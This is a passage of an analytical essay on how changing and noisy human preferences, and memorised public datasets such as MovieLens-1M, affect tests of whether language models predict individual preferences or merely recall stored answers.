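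Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, give limits on the error when the correct rule keeps changing. Let Δ be the largest share of cases on which the right answer can change between one example and the next, and let *d* measure how flexible the family of possible rules is. If the learner looks back over *n* examples, the limit on its error is, leaving out constants and logarithms:

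Δ*n*/2 + *d*/*n*

As the learner uses more history, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when *n* is √(2*d*/Δ), where it equals √(2*d*Δ). If the rule drifts four times as fast, the best amount of history to use halves and the limit on the error doubles.

In practice, nobody knows Δ in advance. Hanneke and colleagues present a method for choosing how far back to look based on the data. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that its own method does nearly as well as it would if given the best window in advance.

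Earlier work that Hanneke and colleagues review also shows that, for some families of rules, no method can guarantee an error much below this limit. Change therefore makes prediction harder even for an ideal learner, so a drop in a model's accuracy after preferences change is not by itself evidence that it relied on memorised answers.

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly text loses its value for training. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on Reddit posts from different periods between 2006 and 2018, and tested how well each one predicted text from other periods. They worked out how much text from the test period would have given the same accuracy. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was worth as much as 50 MB of current text.

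Valavi and colleagues also prove that, once the underlying distribution has changed, even unlimited old data is worth only a limited amount of current data. The formula for stored answers has a similar limit, because a model that has memorised everyone's old answer still scores only *s*. For this reason, the researchers reject the usual practice of discounting old data at a fixed exponential rate. How much value a dataset loses with age also depends on its size, and adding old data can even make a model less accurate.

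Thomas and colleagues found the same general pattern in web text. They trained a separate model on each year's text, and each did best on text from nearby years. Accuracy fell more when models were tested on text newer than their training data than when they were tested on older text. The researchers still advise developers to keep old data but sample it less often, because the right balance of old and new data differed between subjects.

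Recommendation models can lose accuracy much faster. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) trained one on interactions from before 2022. Its performance on later interactions had dropped 3% after a week and 6% to 8% after a month, depending on the measure. As with the Amazon reviews, new products may explain part of the drop.

### Why old preferences remain useful

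The best evidence that old choices keep their value comes from film ratings. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million dated ratings by about half a million Netflix customers and tested predictions on each customer's later ratings. Koren tried giving older ratings less weight, at various exponential rates and in two types of recommendation model. Predictions improved as the weight given to older ratings increased, and were best when ratings of all ages counted equally, even though the customers' tastes changed.

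Koren's explanation is that many old preferences persist and that even outdated ones reveal patterns across films and customers. If many people rated two films alike within a short time, the films are probably related, even if the ratings are old. An old rating can therefore help predict what other people will like, even if the person who gave it no longer agrees with it. *Is Sliding Window All You Need?* (2026) adds that the value of old interactions depends on how quickly users' aims change, so Koren's result may not hold for every service.

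Koren modelled each customer as having a stable taste, a gradual trend and a separate adjustment for each day, rather than discounting old ratings. This reduced the typical error from 0.891 to 0.880 stars in the largest version of the model. The smallest time-aware version, which described tastes with 10 numbers, had a lower error than a basic model with 200.

Not all of this improvement came from tracking lasting changes in taste. In a simpler model of only customers' generosity and films' popularity, accounting for gradual trends in generosity lowered the error from 0.977 to 0.973. Adding daily adjustments lowered it to 0.961. Koren suggests that these adjustments reflect a customer's mood or different members of a household using the same account. They can help with other ratings from the same day, or keep that day's quirks out of the long-term estimates, but they can't forecast a change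 in taste. Koren did not try to forecast such changes and considered this too difficult with so little data on each customer.

An outdated answer can be very valuable when changes follow a pattern. One of Koren's examples is a fan of psychological thrillers who prefers crime dramas a year later. Suppose most such fans make this move. Copying the old answer would then usually be wrong, but a model that has learned the pattern could use "psychological thrillers" to predict "crime dramas". This would give it an advantage over a model given only the person's age and country.

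This means *m*(*s* − *g*) can understate how much a stored answer helps. Suppose none of the stored answers still holds, but the model can use them to predict the new choice 90% of the time. With *g* at 0.40 and *m* at 0.10, the stored answers add 5 points to the score, almost as much as if nobody's preferences had changed. The model would have generalised a pattern of change to new people, but it would also have benefited from memorising their records. We can't tell from the score how much of the gain comes from each.

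### Scoring changed and unchanged answers separately

Pure recall is much easier to recognise if the tester divides the test cases into people whose preference has changed and people whose preference has not. A model that always repeats the old answer gets 100% on the unchanged cases and 0% on the changed ones. The overall score hides this, because it is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = *s* × (accuracy on unchanged cases) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy on changed cases)

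If *s* is 0.85, pure recall scores 85% overall. A model that gets 94% of the unchanged cases and 34% of the changed ones right also scores 85%, although it can evidently anticipate some changes. Wen and colleagues' flipped labels work on the same principle.

Counting how often a model gives the outdated answer in the changed cases also helps distinguish recall from guessing. *HorizonBench* makes this possible by including the outdated answer among the options. A model that guesses at random among five options also does badly on these cases, but it picks the old preference only a fifth of the time, while a model that relies purely on recall picks it every time.

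Testers need separate scores for changed and unchanged cases, because a model can do well on the changed cases just by assuming that every preference has changed. If it always picks at random from the four options other than the old answer, it gets 25% of the changed cases right but none of the unchanged ones, and its overall score is below 4%. Testers must also sort the cases accurately, because people sometimes give a different answer when their preference is the same. This response noise puts some unchanged preferences among the changed ones.

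Unpredictable changes create a more serious difficulty. Suppose again that 85% of people keep their preference and the rest switch at random among four other options. Each person's old answer then has an 85% chance of being right, and each alternative has a 3.75% chance. The best prediction for everyone is the old answer, so even the best possible predictor scores 100% on people who kept their preference and 0% on those who changed. We can tell from these scores that a model repeats old answers, but not whether it missed signs of change or had none to detect.

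Cases where a preference has changed are informative only if the model has some clue to the change, such as a run of recent choices that fits the old preference badly. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of clue to decide when to update a model's stored profile of a user. The system predicts new interactions both with the profile and without it, compares the results, and updates the profile once the evidence against it has built up. If a test includes such clues and a model still repeats the old answer, the tester has much better grounds for concluding that the model relies on recall.

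Asking a model for probabilities helps even when there are no clues. In the example with random switching, a model that gives the old answer a probability of 85% and each alternative 3.75% has a cross-entropy of about 0.91 bits, the lowest possible. A model that gives the old answer 99% and divides the rest equally has a cross-entropy of about 1.31 bits. Both models choose the same option for every person, but only the first has learned how often people change.

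## How fast individual preferences change, and how much is noise

The calculations so far used invented rates of change. Real rates are hard to measure because of response noise. Someone may give a film four stars on a good day and three on a bad one, and a tester with only one answer from March and one from November can't tell this noise from a change of mind.

Researchers estimate the noise by asking people the same question twice, usually a few weeks apart at most, so that few preferences have time to change. Test-retest consistency is how often people give the same answer both times.

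### What people answer when asked again

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes. When asked again two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Park and colleagues note that measurement error, uncertainty and real changes of opinion can all cause mismatches. Few people change their views on religion or family life in two weeks, so most of the mismatches are probably noise.

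In the same study, always choosing the most common answer to these questions was right 59.3% of the time, and a language model given only each person's demographic details was right 60.4% of the time. A stored answer is therefore about 19 points more accurate than group prediction, and would be about 40 points more accurate if people repeated themselves perfectly. Noise alone may thus remove around half of the inflation that recall causes, before anyone has changed their mind. This loss happens at once and does not grow as the tester waits.

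*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans for building "digital twins", language models prompted to answer as particular people. A final survey repeated 88 questions two to four weeks later. Average consistency over 17 tasks was 81.72%. Near misses on numerical scales earn partial credit, so this is not the share of identical answers. For example, moving from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale scores 67%, and someone who picked points on that scale at random both times would average about 62%.

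Most of the repeated tasks were also judgement problems, such as estimating probabilities. In the study closest to a preference test, people decided whether to buy 40 products at stated prices. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six language models on the 17 tasks, and the models' average scores ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%.

A stricter measure counts only answers that switch sides. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) used an existing panel whose members rated 14 political statements on seven-point scales, most of them twice, ten days apart. In 8.1% of cases, the two answers fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, which includes a move from 5 to 3 but not one from 7 to 5.

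Bang and colleagues also show that noise alone can produce such switches. They drew pairs of independent answers from a language model playing fixed characters, whose opinions could not change between answers. Across several common ways of describing the characters, 14.9% to 18.1% of the pairs fell on opposite sides. Political scientists have long disagreed about why real people's answers switch. Some hold that many people have no real opinion to report, while work from 1975 and 2008, cited by Bang and colleagues, attributes part of the instability to measurement error.

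### Why noise and change have different consequences

Suppose two groups answer a yes/no question twice, and 80% of the people in each group give the same answer both times. In the first group, nobody has changed their mind, but everyone accidentally answers against their real preference about 11% of the time. In the second group, people always answer accurately, and 20% have changed their minds.

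A model that repeats stored answers scores 80% in both groups. In the first group, even a predictor that knew everyone's real preference would score only about 89%, because the accidental answers follow no pattern. In the second group, a predictor with good enough clues about who had changed could reach 100%. Noise and change both make stored answers fail, but a better predictor can anticipate only the change.

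After a year, stored answers will still be right 80% of the time in the first group, but in the second group they will become less accurate if people keep changing their minds.

This difference makes it possible to separate noise from change with three equally spaced surveys. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, and let *c* be the correlation between people's real preferences at one survey and the next. If both stay constant and preferences drift steadily, the correlations between answers are:

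first and second survey: *r*₁₂ = *ρc*

first and third survey: *r*₁₃ = *ρc*²

Dividing the second by the first gives *c* = *r*₁₃/*r*₁₂, so *ρ* = *r*₁₂²/*r*₁₃. If *r*₁₂ is 0.60 and *r*₁₃ is 0.54, then *c* is 0.90 and *ρ* is about 0.67. Most of the gap between *r*₁₂ and 1 is therefore due to noise rather than changing preferences.

However, people's preferences may fluctuate around a settled taste rather than drift steadily. In that case, the correlations eventually stop falling and recalling past preferences remains useful indefinitely, whereas the correlations keep falling if preferences keep drifting. It takes more than two surveys to tell these patterns apart, however many people take part.

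Noise also makes it hard to identify the people whose preferences have changed. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 people have changed their preference on a yes/no question, and everyone answers wrongly by accident 8% of the time. If the tester asks once before the change and once after, about 183 people will give different answers, and about 140 of them will not have changed their preference. For about half of those 140, the accidental answer is the later one. A model that gives the earlier answer for them has identified their preference correctly, but the tester will count that answer as outdated.

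Asking people twice before and twice after makes it much easier to tell real changes from noise. If the tester counts only people whose answers agree within each pair but differ between the pairs, about 46 people qualify, and only 10 of them have not changed, but the tester misses 14 of the 50 real changes. The improvement will be smaller if people remember their first answer and repeat it.

### Why retest consistency is not a ceiling

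Researchers often compare a model's accuracy with people's own consistency, which was 79.5% in Park and colleagues' study. The best prompted model, which had each person's interview and survey answers, reached 72.8%, or 92% of that figure. A model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. People's consistency is not necessarily the upper limit on a model's accuracy.

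But a retest uses one noisy answer to predict another, and a model may have many past answers to use. In the first group above, a single past answer predicts the next one 80% of the time. The majority of five past answers predicts it about 88% of the time, because accidental answers rarely form a majority. A model could therefore beat the retest figure by about 8 points just by predicting each person's most common past answer. It could also use answers to related questions or from similar people.

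Personality tests also average out noise by combining several questions into each score. In Park and colleagues' study, the correlation between the two surveys was 0.95 for personality scores and 0.76 for single attitude questions with ordered answers. Averaging probably explains part of the difference, though personality may also be more stable than attitudes, and the two correlations are not strictly comparable.

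Averaging works less well when preferences change, because the old answers outnumber the new ones. If someone chose thrillers four times and has now chosen comedies twice, thrillers are still the majority choice. A model has to infer whether the two comedies are noise or the start of a new preference.

### Ratings before and after life events

The human study released with *HorizonBench* tracked preferences around particular events. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences on matters such as food, daily rhythms, planning and risk. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those six then and at the next survey. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

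The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were underway and had complete ratings changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved did so by an average of 3.64 points. The share depends heavily on the threshold.

| Minimum move | Share of events that meet it | Average number of ratings that moved |
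|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 |

The main weakness is that the calculation has no comparison with people whose plans fell through. It excludes delayed and cancelled events, and the appendix has no data on how stable ratings were without an event. Noise could account for much of the result. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of jumping three points by accident, about 17.5% of events would meet the definition without any real change. If the chance were 5%, only about 3% of events would.

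The released data could help settle this. It records which events did not happen. The 52 fixed preferences appear in all seven surveys, so researchers could apply the three-survey method to them. Participants also kept rating the preferences linked to earlier events, and those ratings would show whether a change lasted. From the third survey on, participants could explain ratings that differed by two or more points from their earlier forecasts.

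Even if most of the moves are real, the 17.5% probably overstates how often events change preferences in general, because participants chose the six preferences as ones they expected the event to affect. The sample is also unusual, since all but one of the 160 participants were aged 18 to 39 and 86.9% reported jobs in data annotation or AI training.

### Variation that depends on the situation

People also choose differently in different situations. Someone may want a comedy with friends and a documentary when alone, and may have had both preferences for years. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise. A model can predict the situational part if the prompt includes who is watching. Without that information, this part looks like noise, or like a change in preference if the tester compares a choice made with friends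 to a later one made alone.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* that variation within a person is larger than the stable differences between people. They took three posts each from 1,667 Reddit users who were active in at least three forums. GPT-4o then filled in questionnaires as if it were the author of each post, covering 26 characteristics such as extraversion and willingness to take risks. About 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person, and 26% was between people.

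The 74% includes measurement error, because the calculation can't separate error from the effect of the situation. *Personas Are Not People* also notes this. Harry and colleagues reply that noise is unlikely to explain the split, because it was nearly identical for all 26 characteristics and for two ways of extracting information from the posts. But similar amounts of error in every measurement would produce the same pattern.

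More worryingly, the two methods barely agreed on individual characteristics, with an average correlation of just 0.06 between their scores for the same characteristic in the same posts. Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, but that can't fully explain it, because correlation doesn't change if one method simply gives higher or more spread-out scores. Much of the 74% may therefore be error in reading personality from a single post.

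The study also compares forums rather than dates, so it can't show how fast anyone's preferences change. Variation between situations makes a stored answer less useful, as noise does, but the loss doesn't grow each year.

### Change in what people write and buy

Records of behaviour cover much longer periods than these surveys. Xie and colleagues, in their work on WASP, measured how the similarity between two texts by the same person varied with the time between them. For Amazon reviews, average similarity was 0.488 when the gap was under a week, 0.469 for a week to a month, 0.447 for one to two years and 0.438 for longer gaps. For abstracts of academic papers, it fell from 0.423 within the same year to 0.420 after one year and 0.357 after more than ten.

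More than a third of the total drop for reviews came between the first two intervals. People who review several purchases in one sitting may describe similar products in similar words, which has little to do with lasting tastes. Reviews also differ because they cover different products, so a person who reviews a tent in May and a toaster in June may have the same preferences in both months.

Xie and colleagues also tested how much a person's old texts help a language model predict their later ones. They gave the model a batch of up to eight old texts and measured its cross-entropy on the later ones, where lower values mean better predictions.

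| Texts given to the model | Reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The person's most recent batch | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| A random earlier batch | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| The person's oldest batch | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| None | 2.523 | 2.046 |
| Another person's batch | 2.539 | 2.058 |

For reviews, a random earlier batch provided about two-thirds of the benefit of the most recent one, and the oldest batch provided about a third. The oldest reviews still helped, which is compatible with Koren's finding that old film ratings remain useful. For abstracts, a random earlier batch provided only about a tenth of the benefit, and the oldest was slightly worse than no text. Researchers often write several papers on one project, which may explain why the latest abstracts helped so much even though overall similarity barely fell in the first year.

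Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, reports much faster change in purchases. Bae divided the Amazon histories of 99,355 people into months and compared the product categories in adjacent months on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.795, and 92.2% of the products in a given month were new to the customer. Bae concludes that nearly all users' preferences change substantially.

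These figures are weak evidence of that. Customers had recorded activity in only 5.7 months on average, and many of those months probably contain very few purchases. Someone who always likes five categories equally and buys one product a month has an 80% chance of buying from different categories in two adjacent months. This person would average 0.8 on Bae's measure even though their preferences never changed. Most people also have no reason to buy the same coat or headphones again the next month.

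Bae's other results also raise doubts about whether the measure captures changing tastes. Bae combined it with the rate of new products and the variation in ratings to give each user a drift score. If users with high scores had pasts that were a poor guide, recommendation models should have done worse for them. SASRec did better, ranking the right product in its top ten 10.2% of the time for the quarter of users with the highest scores and 8.0% for the quarter with the lowest. But Bae's own system did better for the low scorers, at 12.4% against 10.8%. Removing the division of histories into months lowered that system's main ranking score by only 1.6%.

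### Which preferences change within a year or two

Stored answers about specific products lose their value fastest. If over 90% of what people buy in a month is new to them, a model that predicts they will repeat past purchases will usually be wrong from the start. It may still do well if the test covers brands or categories, because someone who never buys the same shoes twice may buy the same brand for years.

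Preferences linked to life events can change within weeks, so how quickly remembered preferences go out of date depends on how often such events happen. In the *HorizonBench* study, at least 7.6% of the ratings linked to an event moved by three points or more. If all of these moves were real and permanent, which is a generous assumption, one such event a year would leave about 92% of the related preferences without a large move after a year. One event a month affecting the same preferences would leave about 39%. A test could therefore weaken recall considerably by selecting people who have just moved house or changed jobs, but much less by sampling the general population.

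General tastes and social attitudes probably change too slowly for a delay of a year or two to make recall useless. On the social survey questions, stored answers beat group prediction by 19 points after two weeks. That advantage would disappear within two years only if about a quarter of the stored answers that still matched at two weeks stopped matching, or more if group prediction also became less accurate. The two-week studies can't rule this out, but nothing in them suggests such rapid change, and Koren's film ratings suggest that tastes last.

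The choices that go out of date fastest often do so because people already own the product, have finished the project or are in a different situation, not because their preferences have changed. Memorisation is less useful on a test built from such choices, but a model can still do well by using the fact that people rarely buy two kettles in a row, without detecting any change in what they like.

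## Published preference datasets can be memorised, changes included

Changing preferences stop a model from passing a test by memory only if it has not memorised people's later choices. A fixed dataset can't guarantee this, because a model that memorises the dataset also memorises the changes recorded in it.

Suppose user 7001 in a public film dataset switches from war films to comedies in July. A tester puts the user's ratings up to June in the prompt and asks which of several films the user rated highly in October. A model that relies on the prompt will probably pick a war film, but one that has memorised the dataset can name the right comedy because the dataset includes the October rating.

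A stored copy of the later answer is correct however much the person has changed, so *s* is 1 and recall from the weights inflates the score by *m*(1 − *g*). With *m* at 0.10 and *g* at 0.40, as before, the inflation stays at 6 points however long the tester waits.

Such recall can also be mistaken for prediction. Suppose 15% of people have changed their preference, and a model repeats everyone's old answer except for a random 10% of people whose later answer it has memorised. It scores 86.5%, 1.5 points above the persistence baseline, and gets 10% of the changed cases right, while the baseline gets none. A tester who scored changed and unchanged cases separately would wrongly conclude that the model had predicted some of the changes.

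### What models can reproduce from MovieLens-1M

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from the dataset that Saha and Choudhury used for their film experiment. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, chose MovieLens-1M because it was the dataset that researchers used most often at two 2024 conferences on recommendation and search, where it appeared in 17.2% and 22% of the papers. They tested nine models from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama families and measured three kinds of coverage:

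- Item coverage is the share of the 3,883 films whose title the model gives correctly when it receives the film's number in the dataset.
- User coverage is the share of the 6,040 users whose gender, age group, occupation and zip code the model gives correctly when it receives the user's number.
- Interaction coverage is the share of the million ratings for which the model, given a user's number and current film, names the film that comes next in that user's record.

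The formal definition of a memorised interaction also requires the right rating, but the team counted a match on the user and film numbers alone. The test therefore does not show whether a model has memorised how much someone liked a film or when they watched it.

For films and users, the researchers told the model that it was the MovieLens-1M dataset and to answer each number with the exact matching entry or "Unknown". For interactions, they told it to act as a recommender and continue a user's list based on the dataset. Both prompts included worked examples, and the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next token.

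They also tested the models as recommenders. The last column of the table gives the share of users for whom a model's first recommendation was a film the user had rated but the researchers had left out of the prompt.

| Model | Films | User profiles | Interactions | First recommendation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.76% | 16.52% | 9.37% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.47% | 13.34% | 7.17% | 3.2% |
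| GPT-3.5 turbo | 60.47% | 17.38% | 8.92% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7.65% | 5.84% | 2.08% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.68% | 13.26% | 6.22% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.93% | 10.98% | 6.49% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 15.09% | 15.30% | 8.32% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.01% | 15.81% | 6.83% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.71% | 13.59% | 3.82% | 6.9% |

Some of these figures are reported inconsistently. The paper's text gives 8.02% for GPT-3.5's coverage of interactions, but its table gives 8.92%. The text also gives Llama-3.1 8B an average coverage of 5.82%, but the three values in the table average 7.04%. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, quote memorisation rates of 12.9% for the largest Llama and 80.76% for "GPT-4". The first number is an average of all three kinds of coverage, while the second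 is GPT-4o's coverage of films alone. GPT-4o's average is about 36%, so the gap between the two models' averages is much smaller than the gap between the quoted rates.

The evidence that GPT-4o memorised the film list is convincing. It recovered 89% of the most popular fifth of films and 64% of the least popular fifth. Knowing about cinema doesn't help a model guess which number MovieLens gave a film, so GPT-4o must have learned most of the list from the dataset or copies of it. But the list contains nothing about what any user likes. The objection to using fixed datasets depends on whether models have memorised the user interactions, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

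### Whether coverage explains accuracy

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that the models recommend well partly because they have memorised the dataset. Within both the GPT and Llama-3.1 families, models with higher average coverage made better recommendations. GPT-4o's first recommendation was right almost nine times as often as GPT-4o mini's.

Llama-3.3 70B does not fit this pattern. It has lower coverage of all three kinds than Llama-3.1 70B, but its first recommendation was right 22.9% of the time, against 13.0% for the older model. It was also more accurate than the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Across all nine models, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.77 with item coverage but only 0.45 with interaction coverage. If the models were looking up the missing films in memorised user records, interaction coverage should track accuracy more closely than item coverage does. Nine models are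 too few to settle this, but the correlations fit a simpler explanation, that more capable models have learned more about films, which helps them both to reproduce the list and to recommend well.

The models' lead over conventional recommenders is also doubtful evidence of memorisation. The best conventional method in the 2025 study got its first recommendation right only 4.1% of the time. Di Palma and colleagues' study of ChatGPT also tested conventional methods, on a smaller MovieLens dataset, using nDCG, a score that is higher when the right films are near the top of the list. Two standard methods that rely on similar users or similar films scored 0.28 and 0.27 in that study, against about 0.03 each in the 2025 study. The language models' scores were much closer, at 0.18 for GPT-4 on the smaller dataset and 0.19 for GPT-4o on the larger one. The datasets and their preparation differ, but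 such a large gap between the conventional methods' scores suggests that GPT-4o's lead is due in large part to their unusually poor results in the 2025 study.

### How much a model could guess

The test may also count some things that are not memorisation. Larger models usually memorise more, but Llama-3.2 1B has an interaction coverage of 6.49%, well above the 3.82% of Llama-3.1 8B, which has about eight times as many weights.

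How easily a model could reach 6.49% by guessing depends on what counts as a match. Under the published definition, only the next film in the record counts. Each of the 6,040 users rates a film at most once, so no film can appear in more than 6,040 of the million rows, and a model that always guessed the same film would score at most 0.6%. A model might do better by guessing from the current film, since people may rate a film and its sequel one after the other.

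The paper describes the scoring as exact matches of user and film, which could also mean that any film the user had rated counted as correct. If so, a film picked at random would match about 4.3% of the time, since the average user rated about 166 films, and a popular film would match far more often. Guessing could then produce scores as high as those of all nine models.

Guessing can't as easily explain exact matches on the user profiles, because each profile includes a zip code. If Llama-3.2 1B did reproduce 10.98% of the profiles exactly, it must have memorised many of them. Two later studies make this harder to believe.

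*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mainly investigates whether an attacker can find out whose data a recommender's prompt contains. To check that memorised training data was not distorting the results, the researchers gave models all but the last of a user's interactions and asked for the last one. On MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users, Llama 8B succeeded for about 0.03% of users (roughly 2 people), Mistral for 0.18% (11) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B for 0.22% (13). Picking films at random would get about 2 right. The researchers found no measurable memorisation on two Amazon datasets, covering books and beauty products.

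The studies' results differ partly because He and colleagues did not test GPT-4o or any of the other GPT models in the table. But both studies tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the rates were 3.82% in one and 0.03% in the other. The two releases probably don't differ enough to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

The methods differ more. Di Palma et al. named the dataset, gave the user's number and showed worked examples, all of which could help a model reproduce a stored row. He et al. describe giving only the user's earlier interactions, and asked for one specific film per user, whereas Di Palma et al. aimed to cover every row. A model that had memorised scattered parts of the file could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. The last interaction is more relevant to the argument about change because it is the most likely to reflect a new preference.

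The other study, *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same research group as the 2025 one and used two of the same models, Llama 1B and 3B. It replaced the handwritten prompts with an automatic search. A language model wrote 100 candidate prompts based on five examples. The researchers measured how many records each prompt recovered, and the language model used the best prompts to write better ones.

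| What the model had to reproduce | Llama 1B, handwritten prompts | Llama 1B, automatic search | Llama 3B, handwritten prompts | Llama 3B, automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1.93% | 18.1% | 2.68% | 26% |
| User profiles | 10.98% | under 0.1% | 13.26% | under 0.1% |
| Ratings | 6.49% | under 0.1% | 6.22% | under 0.1% |

The search recovered about ten times as many films as the handwritten prompts but almost no user profiles or ratings. Colacicco and colleagues suggest that models recall these records poorly because they split long numbers into pieces that mean little. This may explain why the new prompts failed, but not why the old ones had apparently worked on the same models. If the models had stored over a tenth of the user profiles, a search this effective on films should have found more of them. The earlier figures for these small models therefore probably reflect guessing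 or the scoring more than memorisation.

Colacicco and colleagues also tried to detect memorisation from the internal activity of Llama 1B. Their methods distinguished real MovieLens titles from invented ones, such as "Storymanji", with 92% to 94% accuracy. On user profiles and ratings, accuracy was only 51% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. They acknowledge that the result for titles may only show that the model recognises the names of real films.

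GPT-4o has clearly memorised most of the film list, but it is uncertain whether it has memorised many individual histories. Neither later study tested GPT-4o, so neither can rule out that its 9.37% reflects real recall. *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 results only as evidence that many models have prior knowledge of the films in the dataset.

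### What happens after a deliberate leak

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination more easily when they cause it themselves. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) further trained Vicuna-7B, an open language model, on leaked recommendation data. They then built seven recommenders on the original model and the same seven on the contaminated one.

The relevant part of the leaked data was a random 10% of MovieLens-1M, including some of the test cases. The researchers drew it without regard to date, so a user's late choices were as likely to leak as their early ones. The irrelevant part was six times as large and came in equal amounts from six other datasets covering music, news, places people had visited and several kinds of products.

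They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a recommender scores a randomly chosen item the user liked above a randomly chosen item the user did not like. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With two liked films and three disliked ones, there are six pairs of one liked and one disliked film, and a recommender that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83.

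On MovieLens-1M, the mixed leak improved three of the seven recommenders and made four worse. It raised the AUC of CoLLM-MF from 0.7228 to 0.7685 and lowered that of TALLRec from 0.7036 to 0.6215. Zhang and colleagues also leaked each kind of data separately for three of the recommenders, using newly drawn samples.

| Recommender | No leak | Relevant data only | Irrelevant data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
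| TALLRec | 0.7036 | 0.8795 | 0.5234 | 0.6215 |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.7228 | 0.8234 | 0.6345 | 0.7685 |
| BinLLM | 0.7379 | 0.8456 | 0.6234 | 0.7823 |

Relevant data helped all three recommenders and irrelevant data harmed them, so the effect of the mixture depended on how strongly each recommender reacted to each kind. TALLRec, which relies on the language model alone, reacted most strongly to both. It was the worst of the three with no leak and the best after a leak of relevant data alone. The other two also use information from conventional recommenders about which users chose the same items, and this information did not change when the language model was contaminated.

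This explanation does not fully fit other data. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the mixed leak with Amazon book reviews, TALLRec improved and BinLLM got worse. BinLLM fell from first to fifth among the seven recommenders, so a reader comparing published scores could easily pick the wrong system.

The harm from irrelevant data probably has little to do with memorised choices. Adding data from Epinions, a product review site whose records have the same form as those in MovieLens, barely changed accuracy. Adding music tags and descriptions of sports products, which have a quite different format, lowered it considerably. Training on text in another format seems to have made the language model worse at this task.

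The clearest evidence of recall comes from dividing the test cases by whether they had leaked. After a leak of relevant data alone, BinLLM's AUC on the film ratings rose by 29.3%, to 0.9587, for test cases in the leaked sample, but by only 2.6%, to 0.7556, for the others. Extra training on MovieLens data may explain the small gain, but the large one is almost entirely recall from the weights.

The exact sizes of these effects are less reliable. If only about a tenth of the test cases had leaked, as the sampling method implies, most cases would have scored near 0.7556, and BinLLM's overall AUC could not have reached the 0.8456 in the table. BinLLM also has the same score to four decimal places after the 10% and 60% mixture as after the 25% and 45% mixture, although the researchers say they sampled the data separately.

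Zhang and colleagues argue that real leaks would do at least as much harm as they measured, because they trained only a small add-on to the model, which can store less than the full set of weights. However, in ordinary training a film dataset appears among trillions of words of other text, whereas Vicuna's further training consisted entirely of leaked data. Real contamination could therefore have a much weaker effect. The mixture also affected larger models less. With a Llama model of 70 billion weights, BinLLM's AUC fell by 1.4% on films and rose by 1.5% on books.

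### The film experiment and a possible reply

Di Palma and colleagues' table includes all three models that Saha and Choudhury tested. The models rank in the same order by coverage of films and interactions as they did in the film experiment, so the ranking that Saha and Choudhury attribute to generalisation could also come from memorisation.

They can reasonably reply that their prompts contained no user numbers and did not name the dataset. Even if a model had memorised every line about user 7001, nothing in the prompt would have shown whether those lines were relevant to the person described. The right answers also depended on how many members of a group had watched each film. To work them out from memorised records, a model would have to find every user who fitted the description and count how many had watched each film, which no language model is likely to do while writing a list of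 ten titles.

The scores partly support this reply. When Di Palma and colleagues asked about individual users by number, GPT-4o did far better than GPT-4o mini. In the film experiment it did only slightly better. The two studies used different measures, but if memorised user records had contributed much to the film results, GPT-4o would probably have had a clearer lead there too.

The reply does not cover everything a model could have memorised, because knowing which films are popular requires no record of any user. It also does not support the argument about change. The prompts in the film experiment were anonymous and asked about groups, so stored records would have been of little use even if nobody's taste had ever changed.

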